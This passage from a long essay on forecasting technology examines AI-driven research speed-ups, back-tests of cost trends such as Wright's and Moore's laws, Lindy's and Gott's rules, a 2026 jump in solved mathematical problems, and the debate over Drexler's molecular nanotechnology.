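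The second step also bears on the compute dispute. If compute and labour were equally important but σ were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would then be at or beyond the maximum, unless compute for experiments had also grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. Its findings count against a very tight compute bottleneck at Anthropic's present scale, but they do not rule out one that appears later.

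Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. One year of faster progress is weak evidence that the acceleration will compound. In the earlier example with s at 1, p at 0.5 and technology growing by 10% a year, suppose AI doubles effective research labour once and then gives no further help. Growth jumps to 20%. It is still 19% a year later and takes about ten years to fall to 14% on its way back to 10%. After the first year, an observer would see that growth had doubled and barely slowed, even though there was no feedback.

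The share of research at Anthropic that Claude led rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, so the help from AI there does not look like a single jump. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended that trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining research tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first quarter of the tasks were. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it might do so soon.

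## How long past technology trends have lasted

Todd's projection extends a recent trend, as most milestone forecasts do. Researchers can check how well this usually works by forecasting the later part of a historical record from only the earlier part and measuring the error. The largest of these back-tests use cost data, because cost records cover many products and often go back decades.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

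Wright's law holds that the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright proposed the rule for aircraft in 1936:

cost = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, w sets how fast cost falls, and B is a constant. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%, so a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

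Moore's law about transistors has a more general form, in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed share each year:

cost = B e^(−gt)

where t is time in years and g is the rate of decline.

People often explain Wright's law by saying that manufacturers learn by producing. If so, a government could lower a technology's cost by buying more of it. Under Moore's law, costs fall at the same rate however much anyone buys.

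If output grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast. Suppose cumulative output of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling cuts their cost by 26%. Both laws then predict that the cost will fall by about 10% a year. The forecasts differ only if output's growth rate changes. If output began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

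### A back-test on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. At successive dates in each record, they fitted several rules to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

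Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on annual output, which reflects economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A rule combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Its extra adjustable constant let it fit chance variations in the data that did not recur.

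Errors grew with the length of the forecast. For example, the group used data ending in 2009 to forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

The choice of rule made little difference to these errors. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, and some of the best forecasts were for slowly changing products such as beer and refined sugar.

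The narrow advantage of Wright's law is also less useful to a forecaster than it seems. The back-test used manufacturers' actual output, but someone trying to date a future milestone would have to forecast output too. A later back-test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

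### A random walk with drift

A line fitted to past costs treats any departure from it as temporary. Solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, so the fitted line implied a sharp drop the following year, back to the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which such departures are permanent:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, as in Roodman's model of world output. Statisticians call this kind of model a random walk with drift. A researcher makes a forecast by extending the average past change from the latest cost.

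The forecast can go wrong because of shocks that have yet to happen, or because the past record gave a misleading estimate of the drift. If v is the variance of the yearly shocks, h years of them add a variance of vh. An average of m past changes has a variance of v/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by h, which multiplies its variance by h². The total is roughly

variance = v(h + h²/m)

Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar panels, and the record covers 20 years. Then v is 0.0225. The table shows how far above or below the forecast the actual cost could be, with 95% probability.

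| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from misjudged drift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | a factor of 3 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | a factor of 6 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 1.01 | a factor of 13 |

Once the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend itself becomes the larger source of error.

The error in a milestone's forecast date also depends on how fast the technology improves. Solar panels have become about 10% cheaper each year, so a threefold error in cost shifts the date by about 11 years. Transistor prices were more erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the same formula gives a sixfold error after ten years. But they fell about five times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so a sixfold error shifts the date by less than four years. Milestones can therefore be easier to date on a fast trend than on a slow one,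 even when the fast trend's level is harder to predict.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected. Yearly changes are somewhat correlated, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. Allowing for this widens the ranges in the example from a factor of 3 to about 4.6 at ten years, and from 13 to about 32 at thirty.

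The researchers chose the strength of the momentum to fit the observed errors, so the fit is not an independent test. Still, a single value worked for nearly every forecast horizon. Forecasts based on longer records were also more accurate, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the model predicted.

The model can also estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. Solar had an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. If the rival's price never moved, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years and a 78% chance after 20. The range of likely dates is wide even though solar has 33 years of data and the target is known.

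### What the back-tests leave out

The random walk model has no upper or lower limit. Its drift is constant, so it cannot represent a trend that breaks because the technology has met a new constraint. Farmer and Lafond note that some of their records contain breaks, and that the measured errors include their effects. But those errors are a reliable guide to future errors only if future breaks are about as frequent and severe as those in the sample.

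Farmer and Lafond's sample probably understates how often technologies fail to get cheaper. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. This makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1956, when the first commercial nuclear plant opened, could not have known that nuclear power would be among those dropped.

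Failed technologies are mostly missing from the dataset because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. A product that manufacturers abandoned after three years, or never managed to make, leaves no such record. The back-tests therefore show how costs tend to change once a technology is established. Molecular manufacturing has no production record, so neither Wright's law nor Moore's law can yet be fitted to it.

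The two studies also measure cost per unit, which can hide changes in the unit. A modern television is much better than an early one, and cleaner, safer power stations cost more to build. Farmer and Lafond think consistent units would make the forecasts more accurate.

### Slowdowns predicted too early

Forecasters have often expected exponential trends in physical quantities to slow soon because all such trends must end eventually. Solar power is the best-known case. A chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecasts in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* with the amount of solar power people installed. Edition after edition showed installation levelling off from its latest value, but it kept growing.

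In the agency's high-renewables scenario, solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond instead extended solar power's past growth rate and projected that solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. With a year to go, its share is still far below that. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does, and that they had no good error estimate for this extrapolation. Forecasters have a long record of predicting slowdowns in solar growth too early. That record is evidence against assuming an immediate slowdown, but it doesn't show that the original growth rate will last.

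Other forecasts have erred on the cautious side, as the solar forecasts did. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, some made by experts and others based on versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Outside technology, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling national birth rates would soon flatten out, but they kept falling, according to Astral Codex Ten.

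Other trends have stopped. Coal-fired power stations became much cheaper to build from the early twentieth century until about 1980, when their costs began to rise. A forecast that extended the trend in 1980 would have been wrong almost immediately, despite about eighty years of supporting history.

An engineer could have identified part of the limit without any cost history. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. Power stations already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement could only halve the fuel needed. The cost of fuel therefore sets a minimum for the cost of coal power, however cheap construction becomes, but it doesn't explain why construction costs started rising in 1980 rather than in 1960 or 2000.

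Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Experts have therefore been too optimistic about nuclear power but too pessimistic about solar power, so a forecaster cannot correct for expert bias simply by shifting every date the same way.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule for forecasters who lack both the long numerical record that back-tests need and the understanding of a technology needed to judge its limits. It predicts that something will last about as long again as it already has. Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers set in Lindy's, a delicatessen. Astral Codex Ten applies it to AI. If the current trend began in 2019 and is about seven years old, the law gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

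The calculation starts from the share of the trend's total life that has already passed. If there is nothing special about the present moment, that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend that ends within two years will have lasted at most nine years, so at least 7/9 of its life must be over. The chance of this is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, a trend of age a continues for at least another h years with probability

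a / (a + h)

This makes the median remaining life equal to the present age. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that another version of the law instead makes the mean remaining life equal to the present age, and that the two versions conflict. The mean version squares the probability above. The table gives the chance that a seven-year-old trend continues.

| Further years | Median version | Mean version |
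|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 60% |
| 7 | 50% | 25% |
| 21 | 25% | 6% |
| 63 | 10% | 1% |

The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 22% in the median version of the law and 40% in the average version. Astral Codex Ten states the law in terms of an average but calculates with the median. In the median version, the average remaining life is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long.

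Ord also shows that the law can hold for things that don't become sturdier with age. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows that chance. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so its expected remaining life grows. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem with balls drawn from an urn. His method gives a seven-year-old trend a 20% chance of ending within two years, close to the 22% from Lindy's law.

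Lindy's law only works if a trend's chance of ending might be very close to zero. It also fails if that chance grows exponentially with age, as the risk of death does for people in later life. The chance of ending may grow in the same way for an exponential trend with a fixed ceiling. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so a trend can go from 10% of its ceiling to 80% in three doublings.

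### Gott's rule and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula by different reasoning. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), an article by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes Gott's account of a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life had passed, it would stand for another 24 years, and if three quarters had passed, it would stand for another two years and eight months. It came down 20 years later, within his range.

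Gott usually gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times its present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about two months to 273 years. A range this wide is more useful for showing uncertainty than for planning.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) argues that Gott's derivation is wrong. Before anyone checks its age, a thing in progress has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life. Once a forecaster learns the age, the prediction depends on what they already believed about how long such things last. Caves found that Gott's formula follows from one prior belief, in which the probability of a total life T is proportional to 1/T². That prior is reasonable only when nothing suggests a natural time scale.

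Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were more than ten years old, and under Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six had died without reaching double their age.

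Forecasters often have some information about the time scales of technology trends. They may know how long it takes to build a power station or a chip factory, or how soon spending at its current growth rate would exceed the income of the whole economy. Astral Codex Ten agrees that understanding the process is better than using Lindy's law, which it offers as a default for people who reject every model of the process.

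The chance that a trend will end within two years also depends on when it began and what kind of trend it is, as the table shows.

| What the forecaster thinks is continuing | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from a method introduced in 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| The scaling of AI since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Rapid AI progress since 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
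| Growth in computing since Moore's 1965 article | 61 years | 3% |

The rule doesn't specify which of these descriptions to use, so people can choose a start date that fits what they already expect of AI progress, with a more recent start implying an earlier end.

Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, showed that the rule has a more basic problem than a disputed start date. Suppose one play has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. The rule gives the newer play a 50% chance of running for at least 10 more weeks. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will still be running in another 10. Both figures can be right only if the older play is certain to be running in 10 weeks if the newer one is, which is absurd.

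The same contradiction appears when a trend depends on several things continuing at once. AI progress has depended on both better chips and rapidly rising investment. Applying the rule to each separately and combining the results would give a different answer from applying it to the period in which both have been happening.

Because of these objections, 22% should carry very little weight against any specific evidence about what drives a trend or what might stop it. It is still a reasonable guess when there is no such evidence.

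### A steady rate that jumped fiftyfold

A trend can also break upwards. For decades, mathematicians solved famous open problems at a slow and fairly constant rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of notable conjectures are resolved within about 100 years, based on a list of conjectures from Wikipedia compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The times fitted an exponential distribution, meaning that an old conjecture was about as likely to be resolved in a given year as a new one, contrary to Lindy's law. AI Impacts cautions that various biases probably distort its data, which cover only conjectures that people remember as notable.

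*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved 54 problems in the top 100, or about one a year. The most in any year was four, in 1984 and 2008. In six months of 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them resolved 32 of the top 100.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
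|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Counting mentions is a crude measure of importance, but the jump is similar at every level of the ranking, so it doesn't depend on where Binder set the cutoff.

No extrapolation from the earlier record would have predicted this result. At the old rate, the expected number of resolutions in the top 100 over six months was about 0.5. By the end of 2025 that rate had held for about fifty years, so Lindy's law would have given it only a 2% chance of ending within a year. A back-test on any part of those fifty years would have made the steady rate look dependable.

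In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest was a long way from research, but AI test results like these gave forecasters some reason to expect a change, even though nothing in the history of solved conjectures suggested one.

Cost helps explain why the jump was so abrupt. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost about $110 on average, though the figure is very uncertain and leaves out exceptions such as the Navier–Stokes problem, at $2.7 million. He estimates that a typical mathematics paper takes more than four months of full-time human work. The number of mathematicians and their available hours had limited how quickly problems were solved. Once AI systems could solve such problems, that constraint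 largely disappeared, and dozens of problems that had been open for decades were solved within months of one another.

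## Molecular nanotechnology: designs without working machines

Molecular manufacturing has no cost history or test scores to extrapolate, because nobody has built the kind of machine it would need. The case for it comes from calculations based on known physics and a comparison with living cells. Both are evidence about what is possible. People have nevertheless predicted when it would arrive, and several of the predicted dates have passed.

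### Drexler's proposal

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, described a route with three steps:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. They build machines from these proteins, using parts like those in living cells, such as the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail.
3. The protein machines build a second generation of machines from tougher materials, which can work without water and at extreme temperatures.

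Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to block the first step. Drexler argued that engineers did not need to, because they could choose sequences that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would have 10^600 to choose from. Drexler gave no date for any of the steps and warned that "it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort" involved.

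Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience. Its first chapter, reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), begins with the observation that coal and diamonds differ in how their atoms are arranged. The book proposed "assemblers", tiny devices that would control chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

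His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced free-roaming assemblers with a factory that could fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those parts into products. Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the field in about 2015, lists the performance that *Nanosystems* proposed:

- Each device carries out more than a million operations per second.
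- The factory assembles a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.
- Production systems can double their own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. He also considers "atom by atom" technically inaccurate, because the machines would place molecules.

### What a calculation can show

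In exploratory engineering, the designer chooses parts simple enough to analyse and leaves a large safety margin, so that moderate errors in the numbers do not change the conclusion.

One example is the effect of heat on a mechanical arm. Its atoms vibrate, so the tip wanders around its intended position by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT/S)

Here T is the absolute temperature, S is the stiffness of the arm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond.

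Suppose a placement fails whenever heat moves the tip more than 0.12 nanometres to either side. The table shows how often a placement would fail, and the chance that a million in a row would succeed.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Failure rate | Chance of a million successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 33,000 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1 in 270 million | 99.6% |
| 20 | 1 in 13 million billion | practically 100% |

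Doubling the stiffness therefore gives a designer a very large safety margin, which is why physics can support a confident claim that precise placement is possible. But if an arm meant to have a stiffness of 10 turned out half as stiff, errors would be about 8,000 times as common, so the same equation gives little idea of how accurate a real machine would be.

A safety margin also doesn't protect against a problem the designer left out. The physicist Richard Jones, one of Drexler's main critics, accepts in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* that *Nanosystems* handles thermal noise correctly, but points out that the book applies the method to only one engineering design, the tip of a molecular positioner. Keeping the tip steady is necessary but may not be enough. Jones wanted simulations of whole mechanisms at realistic temperatures, including the shaking of their mountings.

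None of these calculations gives a date, as Drexler has acknowledged. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he co-wrote, answers the question of when nanotechnology will arrive with "No one knows" and adds that timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature".

### The existence proof from living cells

Drexler's strongest evidence is that molecular machines already exist. The ribosome, a structure in every living cell, joins amino acids into proteins in the order set by genetic instructions. It consists of more than 50 different proteins and several strands of RNA, which can assemble themselves in a test tube.

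Ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can follow a program and build complicated products, including parts for more ribosomes. Some cells also make very few errors when they copy their DNA, about one per 100 billion units according to Drexler's 1981 paper.

But these machines are soft and work in water. A 2005 debate at the University of Nottingham, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped to publish, addressed this difference from Drexler's designs. One speaker cited two natural nanomachines, a virus that infects bacteria and the enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, and asked whether they proved that Drexler's version was feasible too.

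Drexler argues that stiff, dry machines could be useful even though they never evolved, because evolution can only produce what it can build up in small steps. If evolution had produced everything useful, bone would have to be a better structural material than graphite composite, and technology based on the wheel would have to be useless.

Richard Jones argues in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that evolution has adapted cells extremely well to conditions at the nanoscale, where water behaves like a thick fluid, collisions with molecules constantly shake objects (Brownian motion), and surfaces stick together. Cells use the shaking and stickiness to assemble and move their parts, whereas gears and bearings have to resist both. Jones thought Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was the least likely of the available routes to succeed.

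Jones's argument is strongest for machines meant to work in warm water, such as medical robots. Drexler's factories would keep water out. Jones wrote on his website that he would not rule out such machines working in a very high vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero. By the formula above, cooling an arm from room temperature to 3 degrees reduces its thermal movement tenfold. Ribosomes are not evidence for or against machines working in those conditions.

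### Errors, speed and energy

If each of n steps fails with probability p and nothing corrects the failures, the chance of a perfect product is

(1 − p)^n

At one error per million steps, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is 37%, and the chance of completing ten million is about 0.005%. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even at the error rate of DNA copying it would contain around 500 trillion errors.

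A factory could get around this by building in stages. If it makes blocks of a million steps each, tests them and throws away the bad ones, it has to build an average of 2.7 blocks for every good one. Drexler's 1981 paper estimates that checking each step cuts the error rate to roughly the original rate times the share of errors that inspection misses. If inspection misses one error in a thousand, a rate of one per million falls to one per billion, and 99.9% of the blocks come out perfect. Products can also include spare parts, as large computer systems do. Assembly errors therefore don't limit what a factory could build, provided that inspection works and does not take too much time or energy.

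Speed depends on how many devices can work at once. A microscope probe that placed one atom per second would need more than a billion billion years to build a kilogram of diamond. About 5 million billion devices, each placing a million atoms per second, could build it in 10,000 seconds.

The size of each device is then crucial. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz interviewed the chemist Richard Smalley in November 1997, the year after Smalley shared a Nobel Prize. Smalley said that the promise of endless abundance assumed an assembler the size of a cubic micron (a thousandth of a millimetre on each side), and asked what would happen if it took up a cubic centimetre. In this example, the cubic-micron devices would fill five litres and the cubic-centimetre devices would fill five cubic kilometres.

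If devices could copy themselves in 10,000 seconds, one device could become 5 million billion in about six days, after 52 doublings. Almost all the waiting would come before the first working device, so forecasting when molecular manufacturing will matter mostly means forecasting when someone will make the first tools.

If placing each atom wasted as much energy as it takes to break one carbon bond, a desktop factory making a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would give off about 3 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as an electric kettle. If each placement wasted ten times as much, the factory would have to get rid of 30 kilowatts.

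Some of the proposed figures are close to physical limits. *Nanosystems* describes logic gates that lose less than 10^−21 joules each time they switch. At room temperature, erasing one bit must release at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so the gates could meet this figure only if they avoided erasing information, which is physically possible but rules out ordinary designs.

### Smalley, Drexler and the tip of the tool

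Smalley's best-known objections concern the chemistry where a tool meets its workpiece. In the 1997 interview, he described two problems with a robot that picked up single atoms. Its fingers would be too fat to fit between the atoms they had to place, because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. A reaction typically involves 10 to 20 nearby atoms, and each can move in three directions, so a tool might have to control as many as 60 separate motions. Smalley thought an assembler might work if it had a catalyst or an enzyme at its fingertip.

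By 2003 Smalley considered assemblers impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that his designs had never included fingers to hold individual atoms. They would position whole reactive molecules, in which bonds already hold each atom to its neighbours.

Smalley answered that only something like an enzyme could control a reaction so precisely. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy, and that living things make no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. He wanted Drexler to show him any chemistry that could do what enzymes do without water.

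Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machinery would bring the reactants together in the right position and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that with well-chosen reactants, this could be as reliable as switching in a computer. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

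Drexler was right that the finger argument was against a design he had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too broad. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of *A Matter of Size*, notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. That complex is still a protein, however, and does not build diamond.

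The remaining disagreement is about how many reactions would work and how reliably, and neither man had experiments to settle it. A short list of reactions might be enough, because a factory needs only those that make its products and its own working parts. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials, and Drexler discusses only a limited range.

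According to an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, both finger problems are still unresolved, and quantum uncertainty may make atomically precise assembly impossible. The quantum claim is too strong as a general claim about placing atoms, since experimenters have put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. No one yet knows whether a machine could do this millions of times a second, in three dimensions.

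### Making the first tools

Even if a complete nanofactory would work, someone has to build the first one without using another. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler and Jones both favour starting with soft biological materials such as DNA and proteins, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about scanning probes, fine-tipped instruments that can push atoms around on a surface. But Jones doubts that the third step of the 1981 route, using soft machines to develop hard ones, is possible.

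Supporters have acknowledged that much is missing. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* says that earlier theoretical work gave only fragmentary answers about how to use molecular devices in practice. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wants to build diamond-like machinery, has kept a list of technical challenges since 2001 and calls it "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete". The arrival date of any technology that needs many components depends on the last one to be ready, and nobody has a full list of the components molecular nanotechnology needs.

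### The RAND and National Research Council reviews

Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research organisation, in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*. They judged it too immature for a fully credible road map, and thought that much basic research was needed before many of the ideas could be assessed realistically. They recommended a careful feasibility study, partly so that foreign progress would not surprise the United States.

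In its review, requested by Congress, the National Research Council committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and it did not identify specific errors in his calculations. But it placed his work outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of rockets and to studies of space elevators, which would climb a cable into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not suggest a date.

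The committee thought the best line of research towards such factories was as unpredictable as their eventual performance, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theoretical models.

In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a post for the Foresight Institute, Christine called this "quite good" compared with earlier reports from Washington. She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who was on both the committee and Foresight's board, had played a large part in the chapter. If so, the committee was hardly hostile to molecular manufacturing, and its refusal to endorse the performance figures carries more weight.

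Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. According to Open Philanthropy, its report found nothing in refereed journals to suggest that anyone could build such machines. But the report gave the subject little space, and it seems to discuss the assemblers described in 1986 more than the factories described in 1992.

### The committee's own extrapolation

The National Research Council did give one date. It projected that chip factories would reach the atomic scale around 2046 if the dimensions achieved by lithography kept halving every five years.

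This date is sensitive to the assumed pace. Eight halvings would end in 2030 if each took three years, and in 2062 if each took seven. A similar extrapolation made 15 years earlier gave a date about 26 years sooner. In *Unbounding the Future*, Patrick Arnett of IBM says that if transistors stayed on their curve, they would reach the atomic scale "at 2020 or so". To meet that date from 90 nanometres in 2006, the industry would have had to halve transistor dimensions every 21 months.

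The extrapolation also gives a date for atomic-scale lithography rather than for a nanofactory. Chip makers pattern the surface of a wafer, and a finer pattern does not give them a machine that builds solid objects from molecules. *Unbounding the Future* compares the hope that one will lead to the other with using bulldozers to make wristwatches. Atomic-scale lithography in 2046 would provide useful tools, but a nanofactory would need other components too.

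### Forecasts that have fallen due

In the 1997 interview, Smalley said there was "no sensible way of telling" how long nanotechnology would take to become important. Others were more specific. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reports that *Engines of Creation* predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years. In a 1993 *Wired* prediction archived by Elon University, Drexler expected devices to shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, when a million of that era's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, disease and pollution.

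Sceptics made forecasts too. In a 2004 article, Richard Jones addressed the fear that self-copying machines might outcompete natural life, writing that an artificial form of life better adapted to the Earth than natural life was unrealistic for the next 20 years, and probably for much longer.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: molecular assemblers | 1986 | 2016 | Missed |
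| Arnett: transistors at the atomic scale if the trend holds | 1991 | about 2020 | Missed, as the trend slowed |
| Drexler: devices of molecular size | 1993 | about 2015 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: molecular assembly in wide use | 2003 | 2020s | Not met by 2026 |
| Jones: no artificial life that outcompetes nature | 2004 | 2024 | Correct |

All three forecasts of arrival whose dates have passed were too early. The table does not give a reliable failure rate, because three forecasts are a small sample, two are by the same person, and people remember famous predictions better than obscure ones. The one correct forecast was that something would not happen, which is easier to get right when most new technologies take decades.

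A shorter-range prediction did better. In 1989 the protein chemist William DeGrado predicted that chemists would be able to design new enzyme-like catalysts. According to *Unbounding the Future*, a team in Denver announced one a few months later. DeGrado was forecasting the next step in work he was already doing, so his prediction depended on far fewer unknown constraints.

Some forecasts are hard to score because they depend on conditions that may not be met. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. A decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so the forecast has not failed.

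Two other forecasts are still open. *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, showed a 14% chance. It also cites Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, who gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI. The two figures are consistent only if most of the traders' 14% comes from scenarios with transformative AI, or if traders have a much less demanding milestone in mind. The market was very small, so its price may mean little.

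### What laboratories can build

Experimenters have made some progress on parts of the problem. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The arrangement was exact, but it was stable only near absolute zero because no strong chemical bonds held it together.

By 2021 chemists could form strong bonds in this way. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* describes how a surface can do the job of Smalley's fingers by confining molecules to two dimensions and helping line them up for a reaction. This avoids the finger problem for flat structures, but the method depends on the surface, so it does not show that a tool could build freely in three dimensions.

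Other groups have made machines out of single molecules. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* describes an arm that moves a short chain of amino acids from one place to another. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes a device that makes chain molecules and is named after Drexler's concept. Its introduction describes catalysis by molecular machines as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage. Such work also qualifies the Metaculus essay's claim that no laboratory is developing nanorobots, though none of these devices comes close to a factory.

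The first step of Drexler's 1981 route, designing proteins, has gone much further. DeGrado's group had designed a simple protein from scratch by the end of the 1980s, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to David Baker for designing proteins by computer. Drexler now argues, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that AI has made progress possible again. He cites, among other work, a 2024 AI system that models and designs proteins together with other kinds of molecule.

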